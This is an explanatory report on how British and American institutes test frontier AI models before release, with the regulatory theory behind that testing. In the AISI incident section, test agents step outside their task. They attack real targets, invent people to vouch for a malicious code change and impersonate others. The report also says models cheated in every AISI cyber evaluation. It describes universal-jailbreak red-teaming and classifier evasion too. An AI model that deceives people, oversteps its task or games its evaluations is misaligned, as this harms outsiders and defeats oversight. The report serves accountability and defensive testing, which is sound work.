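Secrecy does similar damage, because a company that passed can't prove it if the institute's findings are classified or a contract forbids their release. Outsiders then can't tell it from a company that failed. A public statement that only confirms testing took place helps little, because both companies can truthfully make it.

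A company's gain from sharing results also depends on the audience's power over it. A customer who sees a good result may pay more, but an authority that sees everything about a company can set the toughest conditions the company would still accept, which leaves the company with no reward for its openness. Even a company with good results may then prefer to keep them private.

### The commitment problem

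An official may sincerely promise not to punish companies that report their flaws. Once a report arrives, the official has evidence of a fault and may face a minister or prosecutor who wants action. Leniency helped the authority get the report, but it may no longer serve the authority's interest. Companies can foresee this and withhold information from the start. Testing institutes have this problem too, because they belong to governments that can impose penalties, and a later government may not feel bound by an institute's promises.

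Companies also worry that the findings of their own internal checks will be used against them. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) examined firms that check their own compliance with environmental law. Commentators had suggested that this fear led firms to do so too rarely. Pfaff and Sanchirico analysed both a firm's incentive to look for violations and its incentive to correct them, and found the conventional remedies inadequate.

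Fines and required repairs can leave a company better off financially if it doesn't look for flaws, as an example with invented figures shows. A company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its product has a hidden flaw, which would cost $10 million to repair. A regulator has a 10% chance of discovering any flaw itself, and would then fine the company $50 million and require the repair. If the company doesn't look for the flaw, its expected cost is 0.25 × 0.10 × $60 million, or $1.5 million. If it looks and reports what it finds, it pays the fine and the repair bill whenever there is a flaw, so its expected cost is 0.25 × $60 million, or $15 million.

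A safe harbour is a promise that a company acting in good faith will not be punished for what its cooperation reveals. Removing the fine in this example cuts the expected cost of looking to 0.25 × $10 million, or $2.5 million, but not looking is still $1 million cheaper. If the regulator also doubles its own chance of finding flaws to 20%, the expected cost of not looking rises to $3 million, which gives the company a reason to look. A safe harbour therefore works better when the authority also inspects. A law that requires companies to report only the dangers they know about discourages looking, because a company can avoid the duty by not investigating.

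The problem is simpler when the company already knows about the violation. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* shows that an authority can then offer a smaller but certain penalty to anyone who reports. A 10% chance of a $50 million fine is an expected fine of $5 million. If reporting brings a guaranteed fine just below that, the violator has a reason to come forward and the authority saves the cost of an investigation, while the incentive to avoid violations hardly changes.

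American states have tried safe harbours of different strengths for companies that audit their own pollution. In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Guerrero and Innes compared their effects from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity tended to reduce both pollution and government inspections, while sweeping immunity tended to increase both. This is probably because companies with complete protection have less to fear from causing a violation. An AI safe harbour could therefore cover flaws that a company reports and repairs promptly, but not repeated failures or harm that it knowingly allowed. Regulators who run sandboxes already offer some legal relief of this kind.

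### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Safe harbours fit into the wider approach of *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that a regulator should not decide in advance to be strict or lenient. Some companies obey the rules because they think it right, and others only when it is in their interest. A regulator that treats them all as cheats will antagonise the willing ones, who may then do the legal minimum and hide their problems, while one that trusts them all will let the others take advantage.

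Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is to begin with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. They arranged the possible responses in a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should be resolved. Above it come warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. When a company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. This resembles tit for tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player cooperates at first, then copies the other player's last move, and so forgives as soon as the other cooperates again.

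Intermediate penalties matter because companies know that a regulator will rarely use a drastic penalty for a modest offence. Britain's AISI can use only persuasion. The American government showed greater leverage in 2026, when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but without a federal law on frontier AI, it had no graduated penalties to use first.

Responsive regulation also has limits for AI. Moving up the pyramid takes time, and a model may be obsolete before the regulator goes beyond a warning letter. The regulator also learns which companies to trust from their small failures, which is a poor method when the first failure could be catastrophic. For such dangers, a regulator would need to start well above the base of the pyramid.

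### Companies that reported their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a version of this approach in 1995 with its Audit Policy. The EPA could reduce or waive penalties for a company that set up a system for checking itself, reported a violation within 21 days and corrected it, normally within 60 days. It also gave a loose assurance that it would not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that had caused serious harm. Between 1997 and 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities used it to report violations ranging from missing paperwork to missing pollution-control equipment.

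Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether these facilities then became cleaner and whether inspectors treated them differently. They matched each one with others in the same industry that had exactly the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The resulting sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves. They compared how the two groups changed from two years before the report to five years after it. This removes the effect of differences between facilities that stay constant over time, such as location.

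After reporting, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills from ruptured tanks, than the comparison group would suggest. That was about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an average of 1.7 before reporting. They also received 17% fewer inspections, although the EPA had never promised this. EPA staff disagreed about how to treat such companies. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a report would make a company seem less suspicious, while another thought a facility with one mistake probably had more.

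The gains were concentrated among facilities with no citations in the year of the report or the two years before it, which had 23% fewer releases and 23% fewer inspections. Among facilities with citations, releases fell by 7%, which could easily be chance, and inspections did not fall measurably. The difference in releases between the two groups was of borderline significance (p = 0.06). The study therefore gives better evidence that self-policing helps facilities with clean records than that it fails at the others.

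Matching facilities on their records can't account for differences between their managers. A new manager determined to clean up a plant might both report old violations and prevent new spills, and the policy would then get credit for the manager's work. Another limitation is that the figures on releases come from the companies' own reports to the EPA. Toffel and Short reached the same broad conclusion in the published version (2011), that self-reporting facilities improved and deserved the lighter enforcement they received.

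Toffel and Short explain the results with the economic theory of signalling, in which an action is informative about a company only if a worse company would find it too difficult or risky to copy. Reporting a violation is risky because it invites scrutiny that a badly run facility may not survive. Joining WasteWise, another EPA scheme, could take no more than filling in a short online form. A review they cite found that members of voluntary environmental programmes did no better than non-members. By the same reasoning, signing a testing agreement is weak evidence that an AI company is safe if the company can choose which models to submit and keep the results private. Handing over transcripts that might contain unknown incidents is much stronger evidence.

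*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves, using industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their word, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace conventional enforcement. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short said that watching companies works better than warning them.

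The two studies are in some tension, because inspectors visited companies less often as a reward for reporting themselves, yet frequent inspection was one of the things that made companies keep their promises. If inspectors cut visits too far, companies may stop the behaviour that earned the reward. The findings support Ayres and Braithwaite's preference for keeping penalties in the background. They also suggest that the regulator should keep visiting even when all seems well, which a testing institute can't do if companies can exclude it at will.

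### What authorities gain, and how they can lose their independence

Access lets officials prepare for a model before the public has it. If they learn that it is unusually good at finding software flaws, they can warn hospitals and power companies to update their systems. Access also gives officials influence that the law does not, since raising a well-founded concern with the company before release may be enough to get a weakness fixed.

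The authority in turn comes to depend on the company for models, explanations and often technical help, so, like METR, it has reason to avoid a quarrel that would cut these off.

Access also exposes officials to blame. If a model causes a disaster a few months after an institute tested it, people will ask why the institute did nothing, even if it had no power to act. Officials may protect themselves by testing only narrow questions or by asking for long delays, since the public notices a harmful product more readily than a useful one that arrived late. An authority that raised no objection before release also has a motive to play down a flaw found later, because it now shares responsibility for it.

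Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The best-known theory of it comes from the economist George Stigler. His paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries often seek regulation because governments can give them things they can't get by competing, such as subsidies or barriers against new firms. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both. If a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $1 and gives five firms $20 million each, the firms will hire lobbyists, while few consumers will even read about the rule. Stigler supported the theory with US states' limits on lorry weights in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries and where lorries competed less with railways.

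On this view, a leading AI company might support demanding tests because it can afford them and a smaller competitor can't. The prisoner's dilemma above gives a more innocent reason to support them. Observers can't tell the motive from the company's support alone, so they need to look at the rule's details, such as whether it exempts developers of weaker models.

Critics object that Stigler's theory explains too much. Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, showed in 1976 that a politician who wants votes will usually compromise between producers and consumers. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to laws on pollution and car safety, which imposed heavy costs on a few organised industries for the benefit of millions of unorganised people. In 1978 Congress began to dismantle the regulation that had shielded American airlines from competition, although most large airlines opposed the change.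 Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They want evidence that industry pushed policy away from the public interest, and they regard capture as a matter of degree that good institutions can limit.

Daily contact with companies puts a testing institute at greater risk of capture than lobbying does. Officials who learn the subject from a company's engineers may come to see its problems as the engineers do, and some will hope to work there later. The longest experience of this comes from aviation and banking, where inspectors have worked inside companies for decades. Agreement between an institute and a company does not prove capture, since the company may be right. To show capture, an outsider would have to compare the institute's conclusions with the evidence, which is often confidential.

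Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that their approach made capture easier, because the trust, discretion and repeated contact that help a regulator cooperate with a company can also help it collude. They proposed giving a third party, such as a trade union or consumer group, access to the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to take legal action if the regulator failed to. An AI version would need people whom companies trust with trade secrets and the government trusts with classified findings, and who don't depend on either for contracts.

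## Britain: testing by invitation

Britain's testing of frontier models has depended on the companies' permission from the start. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He gave no dates or details of any tests, and "priority" access could have meant access to a model already on sale.

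The government could not have made much use of access at the time. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired its new AI taskforce, recalled in a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) post that the technology department had one AI researcher when he arrived that month. The taskforce became AISI in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

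In February 2024 the institute said it had begun such testing. The Financial Times reported the same month that companies wanted to know more about what the tests were, how long they would take and what feedback would follow. In April, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the institute test their newest models before launch, though Google DeepMind came closest to doing so. Nick Clegg of Meta objected that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

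AISI responded by becoming more useful and moving closer to the companies. By May 2024 it had over 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" to emphasize threats such as weapons and cyberattacks. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so it was seeking to work with a company whose models it was also testing. In July 2026 AISI moved to a new department under the prime minister. Its budget is about $80 million a year, eight times that of its American counterpart, based on figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

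### How a test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first chooses which models to test. In October 2024 it said it had focused on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. AISI then needs the developer's consent, unless anyone can download the model. In July 2026, for example, AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skills.

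For a closed model, the company decides when to grant access and to which version. AISI can get much more access than a customer does. During red-teaming in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. AISI can also switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with hacking.

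The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act without supervision, safeguards and effects on society. The simplest consist of hundreds of questions, with the answers marked by a program. To test safeguards, specialists look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's refusals on many harmful subjects. The most elaborate cyber tests use a range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into.

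AISI published results from its newest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. A model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems, and has to gain administrative control of the research section. The range has no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At that length, a tester could complete only three GPT-6 Astra runs one after another in a week.

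The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended. The simulated network was also small and had no real users. The result is still strong evidence of a jump in skill, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the same range.

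Two other AISI findings from 2026 affect how to read such scores. AISI saw models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use changes the measured result, so a failed test may mean only that the limit was too low.

AISI shares its findings with the developer and the British government. It told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about Zero Energy before publishing, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, used the results to urge organisations to review their risk assessments. AISI also advises on questions that go beyond individual models. On 30 November Burnham quoted a letter in which AISI wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

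The public has usually learnt less. When AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, it replaced the models' names with colours, so customers could not use the results to choose a product. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations of named models by February 2026. The article also reported results for 22 anonymous models, in which 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or get a model to do something illicit produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about 3%. Since April 2026 AISI has named models more often.

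A company that disagrees with a finding can dispute it publicly or release the model anyway. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter safeguards, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported. This response is compatible with the result, because AISI had measured what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Only a test of the released product would show how well the safeguards work.

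### The joint tests of 2024

The two detailed evaluations that Raconteur counted were joint British and American tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both took place before release, but the public reports came out about four weeks after Sonnet's launch and two weeks after o1's.

The two institutes ran separate, complementary tests of the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards. They compared each model's scores with those of earlier models to judge how much danger its release would add to what was already available.

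Sonnet did far better than the other models in biological research, engineering and reasoning, but AISI found several ways to jailbreak it. OpenAI's o1 did worse than the company's GPT-4o on general reasoning and coding, and about as well in biology. It had unusual trouble with reliability and using tools, so its scores may have understated its skill.

The institutes' joint report on o1 also gives its results on 40 public hacking puzzles. The model solved 18 (45%), against 14 (35%) for the best earlier model, a small enough difference to be luck. The institutes called the findings preliminary and noted that they had limited time and resources. Neither report judged whether the model was safe to release.

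### Late access and an unchecked repair

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published a short account of its safety about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google answered that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. Time magazine reported that AISI had received it only after the March release.

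Much of the dispute is about wording. The companies had promised in Seoul to assess risks before release, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain publicly what part, if any, governments played. Google could comply with that text without giving AISI any access before launch, although the delay in publishing anything was harder to defend. The 2023 promise of early access applied more directly, but nobody had defined "early". Google could also say that an experimental version was not the final product. That distinction matters little for safety, because members of the public could already use and misuse the model while AISI was waiting.

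In April 2026, OpenAI gave AISI timely access to GPT-5.5, but AISI could not finish its testing. AISI found it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Anthropic had withheld a model of similar skill, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. OpenAI chose to release GPT-5.5 widely, relying on refusals and filters to stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help, and to offer more help to people it had vetted.

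This made the safeguards more important than usual, but AISI never got to check OpenAI's fix for the universal jailbreak that AISI's experts had found in six hours. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should decide this for itself. He accepted that the fix might have worked and that OpenAI could also watch for abuse and ban accounts.

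Six hours was a respectable result for the time. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across successive models, though they had broken every system they tested. Inviting AISI to test also did some good, since OpenAI fixed a flaw before customers got the model, but there was no second round of testing. A company could agree in advance to delay release until AISI has tested the repaired version, but AISI cannot require this.

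### When the test itself does harm

Deeper access also gives testers more responsibility. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents had been taking unauthorised actions against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and published an account of the incident a week later.

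AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs comparing seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. Both models also ran in configurations that their developers do not sell.

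In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people rely on. It proposed a change to a small open-source project, invented people to vouch for the change and emailed the maintainers under false names. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent then used a second account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

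The agents had not escaped, because AISI had given them open internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Its monitoring was not designed for following a test in progress. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions, but not that agents set up this way attacked real targets. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider a risk that had seemed acceptable with weaker models. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which made them look impossible to solve by permitted means, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

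A tester with only a customer's access would have run a smaller risk, because the classifiers would have stayed on, but it would also have learnt less about the models. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work. It also built simulations of the same kind of attack, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

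AISI disclosed its own mistakes, named the models and planned an outside review by METR. A private tester bound by a confidentiality agreement might have found that harder. But AISI published voluntarily, just as OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their own incidents, and no British regulator routinely inspects AISI's laboratory.

### Washington asks to go first

In April 2026 AISI was one of the few foreign bodies with access to Mythos, which Anthropic had otherwise limited to American organisations. By September it was no longer an exception. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which was available only to some American organisations. He also said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

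Later that month Politico revealed that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for American agencies to go first. An official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. There is a reasonable case for this, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software threatens anyone who has not yet repaired them. But outside testers often get only a week or so before a release, so having to wait can mean being excluded.

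The news broke while Burnham was at the United Nations, promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that British officials played down the effect. After Washington reversed its decision, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when Bloomberg asked how long the access would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

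### Trusted or dispensable

AISI's supporters think companies trust it because it lacks power, since a company has less to fear from showing its flaws to a body that cannot fine it. AISI has protected this position, stressing that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which it published on the day of Narayan's announcement. De Zoete also credits "trusted relationships" for its access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

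AISI's lack of legal power may make companies less afraid to cooperate, but they also need to get something out of it. AISI had no more legal power in April 2024, when most developers kept it waiting, than it has now. Since then, it has built up its staff, its tools and its reputation for finding things that the companies had missed.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri counter that an institute relying on companies' goodwill can lose access whenever circumstances change. In September 2026 a request from Washington put AISI's access in doubt, although its expertise had not declined. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British oversight. It also links safety to adoption, arguing that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

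The committee treats the lack of power to stop a model as a separate gap. Parliament could therefore require companies to give AISI access without letting the institute block releases. The institute itself would still pose little threat to companies, although other authorities might act on its findings. Such a duty could have set the date when AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro and given it time to test the repaired version of GPT-5.5, because Google and OpenAI wanted British customers for both models.

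A British law requiring access would have helped AISI less with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain and Parliament could not have made access a condition of selling it there. The American government can also restrict what American companies send abroad, whatever British law requires, so AISI depends on it as well as on the developer for access to such models.

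## The American testing agreements and the flaws they helped to fix

The United States has legal authority over most of the leading AI developers, but it too began testing their models by agreement. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST is the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. According to its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, for joint research on measuring the models' abilities and risks and reducing those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

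Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the companies could refuse any part of it. The announcement does not define "major" or set a minimum testing period. It also does not require a company to delay a release until the institute has finished testing, or to adopt the institute's suggestions.

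On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as all the major American labs, a list that leaves out Meta. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that their developers had not yet released.

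According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the companies frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. In return, the companies get feedback that may lead to "voluntary product improvements". The government gets a clearer understanding of what the models can do and where the United States stands in international competition.

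Microsoft has large testing teams of its own, but its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only governments and their institutes have. Microsoft also agreed to develop test methods and datasets jointly with NIST. That should make the tests more realistic, but CAISI would need to keep some test questions private.

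### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best evidence that the agreements improved products comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI was launching ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. Such a product is riskier than a chatbot because it may work in accounts the user has logged in to.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI received early access to its agent, which helped the CAISI team understand how the system fitted together, and later red-teamed the released product. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

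CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections seemed to prevent their use. After further work, a team with expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. A tester with only a few days and many other things to check could easily have recorded the flaws as harmless. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for weaknesses.

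This is the agreements' best-known success, but CAISI attacked a product that customers already had, so the work was not pre-deployment testing. Early access gave the team a head start. OpenAI reported no misuse of the flaws, and the quick repair limited the time anyone had to exploit them after CAISI's report.

### Months of attacks on the safeguards

The collaborations on safeguards lasted longer and went deeper. From May 2025 Britain's AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. CAISI and AISI both tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that detect attempts to get dangerous help from Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers that work. The testers received far more than any customer or real attacker would have:

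| | OpenAI, for AISI | Anthropic, for CAISI and AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Helpful-only versions, with certain guardrails removed | Versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguards | Non-public prototypes, with some protections and account bans switched off during tests | Several early versions of the classifiers, then later ones as Anthropic improved them |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, safeguards reports and detailed content rules |
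| Information during tests | The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | The classifiers' scores |
| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily communication in critical phases |

The scores and the monitors' reasoning matter because a tester who learns only that a filter blocked a message has to guess why. The score shows the tester whether a new attempt came closer to getting through. Charnock and colleagues put sharing the filters' responses in the middle level of their proposed access scheme, so on this point the companies went beyond ordinary black-box testing.

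AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, in rounds that continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration to follow up a result. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering changes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to extra training for its classifiers. Testing the whole product rather than the model alone was especially useful because it revealed gaps in the configuration that could let harmful material pass unnoticed.

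According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. But AISI tested with bans switched off, so its tests did not measure how quickly a ban would have come. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, so not all of the improvement can be credited to AISI.

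Anthropic's collaboration began with consultations and took about a year to reach this depth. Before and after release, the government testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic patched most of the weaknesses it described. One was serious enough that the company redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of problem. When it published its account in September 2025, it was still working on another, which the testers had found with a new automated system.

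The two companies drew similar lessons. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration can achieve more than one-off evaluations before a release. Anthropic found that testers need deep access and enough time to get to know a system. It also recommended combining government testers with public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw. Bounties bring in many varied reports, while a small expert team is better at finding subtle weaknesses that require detailed knowledge.

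Anthropic did not apply the lesson about time to every test. Later that month it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI had examined for less than a week. Testers can work on safeguards for months because many of the same filters carry over from one model to the next, but they can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Even so, the thorough safeguards work is a poor guide to how long testers usually get before a launch.

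### A filter for nuclear misuse

In the work on safeguards, the government testers supplied skill and persistence, and a company could in principle have hired people with both. But for nuclear weapons, Anthropic needed knowledge that is secret under American law, so in April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

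NNSA staff spent about a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's classification low enough to share it with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier.

Checking the classifier raised a second secrecy problem, because the NNSA could not share classified material to test it with and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

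Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that weapons prompts made up about 73% of the test set. Every error was a missed weapons prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that it mislabeled make up the 5.2% of weapons prompts that it missed (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73).

Most real conversations are harmless, unlike most of the test prompts, so false alarms matter much more in real use. If the test had 300 prompts, about 81 of them harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations could still have raised no false alarms (the approximation is three divided by the number of harmless prompts). Suppose users have 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are worrying. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag 999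 harmless conversations and about 95 worrying ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it produced false alarms. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations about the news. A second system, which had more context because it reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test messages from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately worrying, and someone with a real plan might be more discreet.

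Each side gained something it could not have had alone. The NNSA got monitoring of a popular AI service for a danger the agency exists to prevent. Anthropic got a filter that should not interfere with students and engineers, which makes its product more useful as well as safer. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that they could make similar arrangements with the NNSA.

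### Successes are easier to find than failures

Nearly everything the public knows about these collaborations comes from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details.

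The companies had good reason not to publish weaknesses they had yet to repair, but they could also leave out anything unflattering. OpenAI said how long it took to repair the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but gave no repair time for the dozen or more in its biological safeguards. Neither company listed suggestions it had rejected, or tests it had cut short or declined. The successes were real, but outsiders cannot tell how typical they were.

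CAISI's contribution has since become less visible in public documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, found that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, since AISI has more than three times as many staff. It may also have found weaknesses that are now classified or that the companies chose not to mention. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

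### From safety to standards and innovation

In June 2025, a few weeks before the tests of ChatGPT Agent, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the body that did this work from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used for too long to justify "censorship and regulations", and promised that the new centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation.

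The statement also narrowed the centre's safety work to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI's other duties, which had more to do with commerce, were to serve as industry's main contact in government, compare American systems with those of adversaries, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

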